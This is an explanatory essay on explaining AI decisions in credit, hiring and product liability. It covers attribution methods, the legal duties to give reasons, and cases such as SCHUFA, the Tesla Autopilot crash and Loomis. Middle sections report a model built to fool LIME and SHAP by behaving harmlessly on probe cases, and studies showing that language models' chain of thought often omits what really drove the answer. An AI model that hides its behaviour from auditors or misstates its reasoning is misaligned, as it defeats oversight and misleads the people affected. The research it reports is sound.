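- **Why did it decide this case as it did?** "Mainly because of your debt."
- **What would have changed the result?** "With €5,000 less debt, you would have got the loan."

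An explanation can answer one question about a decision well and leave another unanswered. An applicant who knows that the model uses 40 inputs still doesn't know which of them counted against her. If she learns that she would have been approved with €5,000 less debt, she still doesn't know whether her age also counted against her.

Few people could trace a decision by hand through hundreds of decision trees or millions of weights. Companies therefore use separate software to produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision computed after the fact. The explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computed.

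### Attribution and counterfactuals

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the result. The most popular version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain or cost among several players. To apply it to a loan, one starts with a comparison applicant and changes the inputs one at a time to those of the refused applicant, noting how far each change moves the model's output. The order can matter, so one repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For input i out of n inputs, the result is

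φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's.

Shapley's formula is the only one that meets a short list of sensible conditions, for instance that the shares add up to the whole difference. But *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the formula is unique only for a given v. Some choices of v fill in the missing inputs from similar people in the data, and can then give a share to an input that the model ignores. In a simple model of diabetes, one such choice gave non-zero shares to the seven of ten inputs that had no effect on the prediction.

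A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed a decision. The software usually finds one by searching for a case that gets the opposite decision and is as close as possible to the real one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations as a way to inform people without disclosing the model.

### One refusal, several correct reasons

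Suppose a model refuses a loan only if income is low and debt is high. It refuses an applicant with both. Counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the Shapley values are:

| Comparison | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with high income and little debt | ½ | ½ |
| Someone with low income and little debt | 0 | 1 |
| Someone with high income and high debt | 1 | 0 |
| The average over all applicants | 0.40 | 0.55 |

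In the first row, whichever input changes first has no effect and the other triggers the refusal, so each gets half. In the second row, both people have a low income, so only debt can account for the difference. The last row assumes that 50% of applicants have neither problem, 30% have only a low income, 15% have only high debt and 5% have both. The two shares add to 0.95 because the model refuses 5% of applicants overall. The counterfactual explanation is that either a higher income or a lower debt would have been enough to avoid refusal.

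A loan refusal can have several correct explanations, depending on whom the applicant is compared with. Her debt explains why a colleague on the same salary got a loan and she didn't, while her income explains why her equally indebted brother got one. The bank therefore determines which reason it gives when it chooses the comparison.

The same happens in more realistic models. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) used simulated credit records, so each applicant's true risk was known. It compared refused applicants first with a broad sample of people who had just passed, and then with only the people in that sample whose records were most similar. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice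 of comparison group mattered far more than the model's errors.

Sudjianto and Burakov describe an applicant who had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. They picked her case because the explanation changed so much with the comparison group. People in the broad sample also used 53% on average, so compared with them, the main reason was her overdue account. Heavy use of credit became the main reason when she was compared with people with similar records, who had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their limits.

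### Do the methods agree?

Attribution methods also differ in how they calculate the shares. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME makes many small random changes to the case, records how the model responds, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on data about reoffending, credit, news articles and photographs. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. Some pairs agreed much more closely on other data, such as LIME and SHAP on photographs.

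Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had encountered disagreements between explanation methods at work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled these disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

Later work on credit data suggests the problem persists. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but LIME's top input, outright home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used only SHAP and varied the model. The strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks, but the ranks of those in between varied widely. A bank can therefore be fairly confident about a dominant reason but much less confident about the third or fourth.

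### Hiding a biased input

An explanation can also be false because somebody designed the model to mislead. LIME and SHAP both explain a model by testing it on artificial cases, which often look unlike real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a model built to exploit this, which judged real defendants by race alone but followed a harmless rule on the artificial cases. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in a similar way by recognising emissions tests. When the harmless rule used only one input, LIME didn't rank race as the most important factor in any of the test cases, and SHAP didn't in 84% of them.

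Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) have since found a way to catch this trick. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, they check an explanation by trying to predict the model's decisions on real cases from the inputs the explanation ranks highest. If those inputs don't predict the decisions but race does, the explanation is false. The check detected the manipulation every time in their tests. It should work less well if a harmless-looking input, such as a postcode, closely tracks race, because the postcode would then predict the decisions too.

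Explanations are still not a safe basis for an audit. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that a company can disguise an unfair model, even if the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

### What an honest attribution leaves open

Applicants often want to know what to change, and an attribution may not help with that even if nobody has manipulated it. Suppose income is a model's only input. An applicant's risk score is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, so income must get a share of +0.2. Two models can share these scores, and therefore give the same attribution, even though earning slightly more would lower her risk score under one model and raise it under the other.

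Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for models with many inputs. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients (a related method for neural networks) and every other method that meets two common conditions: the shares add up to the difference from the average, and an input that acts independently gets the same share as it would alone. Suppose somebody uses such an attribution to decide whether a small rise in an input would raise or lower the output. If the model can be as flexible as an ordinary neural network, then

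sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two possibilities. A coin toss achieves one half for each, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A guarantee concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still do well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on eight standard data sets, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. They recommend running the model many times with changed inputs and comparing the outputs, which answers the question directly but requires access to the model.

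### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

A bank that refuses a loan has little incentive to give the applicant the explanation most useful for contesting the refusal. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for such conflicts because the bank can choose the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model. The bank can use any of these choices to change the reason it gives without saying anything false.

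Counterfactuals leave just as much room to choose which explanation to give. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. A bank could tell an applicant that borrowing less would have changed the decision, without mentioning that a different age would have changed it too. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for another, so the advice may no longer work once the bank replaces its model.

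They conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. That is good advice for an authority, but the applicant can't run the model and still needs some explanation. Their experiments show how much choice a bank has but don't measure how often banks abuse it. A regulator could remove much of that choice by prescribing the method and the comparison group in advance, though somebody would still have to defend the choice of group.

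Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can help when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. Fraud analysts and their employer also share a goal, but explanations didn't reliably improve accuracy in an experiment reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 37 people, including professional analysts, completed 3,735 reviews with one of eight versions of Shapley values or with no explanation. The results were too imprecise to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Three versions raised the odds of greater confidence by about half. Explanations could therefore make the people overseeing a high-risk system more confident without making them better at catching its mistakes.

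### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that companies should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace it. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it can't tell whether her case is one of them.

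A readable model can be a points table or a short list of rules. One such list predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts have used and whose formula is secret.

Readable models are often nearly as accurate as other models when the data come in a table with meaningful columns. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, which add up a separate curve for each input, with seven conventional kinds of model on 20 such data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Readability can also help people find errors. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients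 with asthma. Hospitals had treated these patients more intensively, so more of them had survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger, but doctors could see the rule in the model and remove it.

The case is much weaker for images and free text, because one pixel or word means little by itself. The supermarket's CV tool is in between. A language model could extract each applicant's years of till experience, and a points table could then rank the applicants. Anyone could check how the table ranked them, but not how the language model extracted the years of experience from each CV.

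A more basic objection is that several readable models can be equally accurate and give different reasons. An applicant might be refused under one points table because of her overdrafts, and under another because she has changed jobs often. If the two inputs carry much the same information, the data may not favour either table. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when inputs overlap in this way, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and put every input in order. If one model relies more on overdrafts and another more on job changes, a ranking that orders both inputs faithfully must change from one model to the other.

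The reason each table shows is still the actual reason for the refusal, which no post-hoc method can guarantee for a black box. Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally good models, because at least one of them is likely to be readable. But a bank could also pick the model whose reasons sound best. The AI Act already requires providers to document their design choices, so an assessor could ask which other models the provider considered and why it rejected them.

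The loan rule above is a readable model. An applicant who can see that the bank refuses people with low income and high debt doesn't need a calculation of whether debt accounts for half of the refusal or all of it.

### Is a language model's stated reasoning the real reason?

Language models can write out a series of steps before the answer, called a chain of thought, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, the hint caused the switch, and an accurate chain of thought would mention it. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason mentioned the hint at rates often below 20%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that such models still do better than those without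 this training, and that the results vary with the model and the task.

Another test deletes a step from the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to 16 models, most of them since surpassed by newer ones. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical exam questions.

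A reasoning step can be accurate even when the model doesn't need it to reach its answer. For example, a model that can classify a film review as negative without written reasoning may still describe the review correctly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed. These findings raise doubts about explanations of hiring and credit decisions, where a model can easily produce a plausible verdict without working through any steps.

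*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the correctness of a model's answer and the faithfulness of its stated reasoning. However, the paper's measure of unfaithfulness for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty in every model and data set tested (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). Stated reasons may therefore be least reliable in borderline cases, which people are especially likely to dispute.

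Anyone who can run the model can check a stated reason by changing the factor cited, as *Position* (2026) describes. Suppose the CV tool writes that an applicant has too little till experience. The provider adds two years of till work to her CV and runs the tool 20 times, because the ranking may vary between runs. If her rank doesn't move, till experience was probably not what held her back. The provider then restores the CV and changes only the year she left school. If her rank moves, her age probably counted, whatever reason the tool gave. *Position* also proposes training models to pass such tests, though a model trained on some factors could still fail on others.

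In a 2025 study of hiring decisions, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave language models CVs together with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find the real cause of a model's decision in its internal calculations. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that traces how parts of a language model contribute to a single answer. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas. They replaced it with one of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers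 changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be false. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, one model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Internally, it had estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyze. They also had to study a simplified replacement for the model, and the replacement's output matched the original's only about half the time. These figures are from early 2025, and better tools should reduce the effort.

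It is harder to show that a factor played no part in a decision. If researchers trace a rejection to missing till experience, the applicant's age may still have contributed along a path they didn't find. Formal proofs could in principle exclude this for a stated range of inputs, but they work only for far smaller networks. Karvonen and Marks instead located the model's internal signals for race and gender, removed them, and measured the interview rates again. The gap in interview rates between groups fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test. This is good evidence about thousands of decisions taken together, but it can't show why the model rejected one particular applicant.

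All these methods require access to the model's internals. A company that rents a language model over the internet usually lacks that access, so it can only change one line of a CV at a time and rerun the model.

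## Which explanations hold up in legal disputes?

Explanations hold up best when somebody else can check them. They draw on a record of which version of the system produced the result and what data it used, so that an expert can run it again with different facts. The EU's highest court has said that quite a simple explanation can be enough, but that a mathematical formula is not. If a company withholds evidence about a product that injured someone, a new EU law lets courts presume that the product was defective. But there are few rulings so far, and several of the best-known disputes were settled or are still going on.

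Different legal disputes require different explanations. A woman refused a loan needs reasons she can contest, such as a recorded debt that she has already repaid. A man injured by a product needs proof that it was defective and that the defect caused his injury. A defendant linked to a robbery by face-recognition software needs to test that evidence, so he will want to know how often the software is wrong with blurred pictures of people like him. An explanation that attributes half of a result to debt might help the woman a little, but it would not help either man.

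### Who must explain a credit score?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions about them. With credit scores, it was unclear who owed this information. The lender made the decision but usually didn't know how the credit agency had calculated the score, and the agency could argue that it hadn't made any decision.

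The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the agency must explain the score. The same reasoning could cover the supermarket's CV tool, because a recruiter who never opens the low-ranked applications relies completely on the ranking.

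Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* points out that the SCHUFA ruling didn't settle how much a credit agency must disclose. The CJEU settled that in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score. The score showed very good credit, so the agency's explanation didn't account for the refusal.

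An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought a woman whose credit had been scored should receive the formula, her data, the value she got for each factor, and a year of other people's scores to check the result against. The CJEU instead held that the agency must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. The agency must do this however complex its system is. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. For a credit profile, the national court may find it enough for the agency to say how far different data would have changed the result.

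This last point favours counterfactual explanations, which anyone with access to the model can check. But there are usually many true counterfactuals, so a lender could still pick the most convenient one. The words "actually applied" give applicants some protection, because they suggest that a plausible account from a separate explanation method isn't enough if it doesn't match what the model did. The agency must also explain why the score it sent differed from the one that led to the refusal.

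Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company that claims this must show the protected information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law excluded access to trade secrets as a general rule, which the CJEU said a country can't do. An applicant may therefore never see the formula, but a judge can check, with an expert's help, whether the explanation given to the applicant is true.

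### What Article 86 adds

The GDPR right doesn't apply if a person really takes the decision and uses the AI output as one consideration among several. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many of these cases. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer owes that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

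A rejected applicant for a cashier job might learn that the tool ranked her 212th out of 300, that the recruiter opened only the top 60 applications, and that the tool gave most weight to till experience. The first two facts, which describe the system's role, may be more useful to her than the third, which explains her ranking, because they show that nobody read her application. They are also easier to get right, since they come from the logs rather than an analysis of the model.

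The article has several gaps:

- It excludes critical infrastructure and doesn't cover Annex I products at all, so a patient can't use it to ask about a sepsis alert.
- It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right, and other EU or national laws can restrict it.
- It sets no deadline and no standard of fidelity.
- It isn't on the Act's own list of breaches that carry fines, so penalties depend largely on national law.

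It also puts the duty on the organisation that often knows least about the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes how an employer's explanation depends on what the tool's provider passes on, which in turn depends on what the maker of the language model discloses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that providers include standard explanation cards in their instructions for use, which deployers could use to write their answers. This would help a supermarket with no data scientists, but it wouldn't correct an explanation that misrepresents how the model works.

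### Proving discrimination

Even a perfect explanation of one rejection may not reveal discrimination, which usually shows only in comparisons between groups. EU equality law dealt with opaque decisions long before AI. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, a Danish employer paid individual supplements that its staff couldn't understand, and women earned less on average than men. The CJEU ruled that the employer therefore had to prove its pay system wasn't discriminatory.

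Job applicants are in a weaker position. In 2012 the CJEU held in *Meister* that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a complete refusal to give information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. An employer that can't say how its CV tool treats older applicants could be vulnerable under these precedents, although the court hasn't yet applied them to a machine-learning system.

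An equality body can also help. Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, lets authorities that enforce non-discrimination law obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The technical documentation should include the tool's accuracy for different groups, which no individual applicant could calculate.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

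Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the reasons must be specific and must be the main ones the lender relied on. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

Regulation B's official commentary even addresses the choice of comparison group. A lender with a points system can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Other methods are acceptable if they give much the same results. But the two approved comparisons can themselves disagree, as in this invented example:

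| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 16 | 24 |

She lost the most points on debt (10) when compared with people who just passed, and on credit history (12) when compared with all applicants. A notice giving either reason would be lawful, but a lender that names both avoids most of the problem.

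The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on the regulator's sample form. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an accurate reason.

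These circulars are a weak basis for a lawsuit. They never bound lenders or courts, and the CFPB can withdraw guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. The lender's duty to give reasons is more secure because it is in the act and the regulation, and neither makes an exception for complex models. In practice, though, the notice gives an applicant only the lender's stated reasons, and she can't rerun the model to check them.

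### When an AI product injures someone

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It explicitly covers software, and its recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026, since the original date of 9 December would have left products first sold that day under neither the new law nor the old one. A substantial modification through a software update or continued learning counts as putting a new product on the market, so an older system can also come under the new rules.

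The European Union directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. According to its recitals, it doesn't cover financial loss alone, breaches of privacy or discrimination. A person wrongly refused a mortgage or a job therefore has to rely on a different law.

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to compile new documents from its data and to present complex evidence in an understandable form, so the manufacturer may have to do more than hand over the model's weights.

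The directive then makes several presumptions in her favour, which the manufacturer may rebut:

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence |
| A defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use |
| A causal link | The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect |
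| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she has to prove is likely |

The second row connects liability with conformity assessment. The recitals give the example of a product without a logging function that the law requires. The AI Act's logging requirement applies to a sepsis alert only from August 2028. After that, a maker that left out the logs would break the Act and start any lawsuit at a disadvantage. A maker that meets the requirements can still be liable, because a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

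The last row matters most for learning systems. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why this makes her case hard to prove, but she still has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

For that, error rates may not be enough. Suppose an update raises the share of sepsis cases an alert misses from 5% to 8%, and the fault only adds misses. Of every eight patients the alert now misses, it would have missed five anyway. The chance that the fault was responsible for a particular miss is therefore

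(8 − 5) / 8 = 37.5%

The fault would be the more likely cause only if the miss rate had more than doubled. An expert can get a better answer by running the dead patient's readings through the old version. If it raises an alarm, the update very probably caused the miss. The family would still have to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved him. But if nobody kept the old version or the readings, the experts can only argue about the 37.5%.

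The disclosure rules apply only between the claimant and the company she sues. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if a family sues the alert's maker but the hospital holds the logs, the directive doesn't help the family get them.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the system's output. It could have helped people who suffered discrimination, whom the Product Liability Directive excludes. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so such claims depend on national law and on equality and data protection law.

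### The missing data in the Tesla case

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The driver, George McGee, was bending down to find his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle and the two people beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

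After a fatal crash, a Tesla automatically sent the company a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the company told the plaintiffs for years that it couldn't find these data. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's Autopilot computer back from the police and hired a hacker, who found the missing data within minutes in a copy of its memory. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. The judge didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but made the company pay the cost of recovering them.

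The recorded data showed that the car had detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from 116 feet, and had still planned a path straight through them. At 62 mph, a car covers 116 feet in 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs' lawyers used the data to argue that the car had failed to warn the driver, while Tesla used it to argue that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The dispute was over what the car detected and did, which the data could show without an explanation of how the network had recognised a pedestrian.

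In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending, and the Chamber has asked the appeals court to set the verdict aside. Three state attorneys general want the court to at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

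The verdict may be overturned, but the data would matter whichever side won. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today, because Tesla has tightened access. Future plaintiffs will depend more on what the company hands over. In the EU, a manufacturer that failed to disclose such a recording would face a presumption that the car was defective. The driver's share of the blame also wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed the victims, though the manufacturer could try to recover money from the driver afterwards if national law allowed this.

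### Testing evidence used against a person

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge mentioned his high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the tool had weighed its inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court rejected this argument because he could check his own answers and the public records behind the score, and because the score hadn't determined the sentence.

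The court did require written warnings to judges who receive such scores, stating among other things that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and not individuals, that studies have raised doubts about how the tool treats minority offenders, and that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population. These warnings give judges reason to be careful but don't include how often the tool is wrong about people like Loomis.

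The Houston school district rated teachers with a formula, run by the software company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. The teachers' expert had limited access to the system and couldn't reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district might then have to stop basing dismissals on the scores. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

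The score mattered more in the Houston case, where a low score alone could get a teacher fired. The Wisconsin court believed that Loomis would have received the same sentence without his score. The Houston ruling has less authority, because a single trial judge issued it and the case never reached a verdict. It also set a modest requirement, since the teachers asked only to be able to recalculate their scores, not to understand the formula.

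A New Jersey appeals court went further in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), where face-recognition software had helped identify a robbery suspect. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software, including its error rates.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and Britain's Post Office scandal shows how this can harm defendants. More than 900 people who ran post offices were convicted between 1999 and 2015, many of them on evidence from the accounting system Horizon, which had bugs that could create false shortfalls. The accused would have needed evidence of those bugs, but the Post Office and its supplier held the records. Horizon wasn't a learning system, and errors in a learning system can be even harder to find.

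### Disclosure fights over care and hiring

Two US lawsuits depend on how much a tool influenced decisions that companies say people made. The first, from 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long elderly patients will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used it to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care and doesn't determine coverage.

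In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue, because the insurance documents said that doctors and clinical staff would make these decisions. The patients therefore have to prove only that the algorithm was used to make decisions the contract reserved for people, not that the algorithm is bad. Records of how often staff departed from its estimates, and what happened to them if they did, would be better evidence than the model's weights. UnitedHealth has tried to limit what it must hand over.

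The patients also allege that the tool is wrong 90% of the time, since more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. This is weak evidence because, according to the complaint itself, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and they probably have unusually strong cases. A reliable error rate would require reviewing a random sample of denials.

The second lawsuit concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley says employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. That July she ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features. Without that list, most applicants couldn't know whether an algorithm had ranked them. These orders don't settle whether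 the tools discriminate. To show that they do, the plaintiffs will need each tool's outcomes by age and a record of which version each employer used.

### The stalled US rule on machine evidence

Under Rule 702, US federal courts require an expert witness's opinion to rest on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If a party submits an AI system's analysis without an expert, there may be nobody to question. Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* that a proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same test to the machine's output.

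The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on a proposed rule for machine-generated evidence (*Meeting Agenda*, 2026). The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs (Williams, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026).

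In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and planned a conference on it for the autumn. Any version is now more than three years from taking effect (Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026)). For now, judges have to rely on the existing rules, which already let them ask for error rates and a test on comparable cases, but the parties can't count on every judge to do so.

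### What to keep for a dispute

These cases suggest that companies should focus more on being able to reconstruct a decision than on explaining it eloquently. For the CV tool, the company needs to save the model's weights, the code that turns a CV into inputs, the shortlist cut-off, any prompt, and the application as the tool received it. If the company rents its language model, it also needs a contract that keeps the old version available, because the provider could easily retire the model before a lawsuit ends. If the output varies between runs, the expert will need to rerun the tool several times.

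A rerun can show that an applicant would have made the shortlist if she had left school ten years later, but not whether the difference was lawful or whether the tool treats older applicants worse in general. For that, the court needs error rates for people like her, measured on enough cases to be reliable. The CV tool's error rate for applicants aged 50 or over came from only 80 people, so either side's lawyer could dispute it.

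Such records cost money and may help the other side, so a company has a reason not to keep them. Presumptions remove much of this incentive, because a company that can't produce evidence may lose for that reason alone. They can be unfair to a small firm that lost a log file by accident, which is one reason the Product Liability Directive lets manufacturers rebut them. Presumptions also help only people who sue, and someone rejected for a cashier job seldom sues over a few months' wages.

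### Should the duty to give reasons rule out some models?

Some critics argue that if the law gives people a right to reasons, companies should use only models that can supply them, and that it is a mistake to allow opaque models first and then debate how to explain them. The CFPB's 2022 circular comes close to this view, since a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse credit if it can't state the real reasons for the refusal. Rudin's argument for readable models supports the same conclusion, and courts have occasionally acted on a similar principle. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not check how it selected people.

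*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring to argue that generated explanations are inadequate for legal purposes, and calls for "justifiable AI". Under that standard, a bank that accurately reported that its model penalised an applicant's postcode would still have to justify refusing credit on that basis.

The case for requiring readable models is strongest for credit, where they are often nearly as accurate as other models and applicants have a legal right to reasons that they can't verify any other way. A points table would let an applicant check the lender's arithmetic. A similar rule for sepsis alerts or pedestrian detectors could lead to deaths if the readable model missed more cases, and a person injured in those settings needs proof of a defect more than an explanation.

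The CJEU has ruled that a company must explain what its system actually did, however complex the system is, but it hasn't banned any type of model. A lender that takes this ruling seriously may find that using a points table costs less than defending an opaque model in court.
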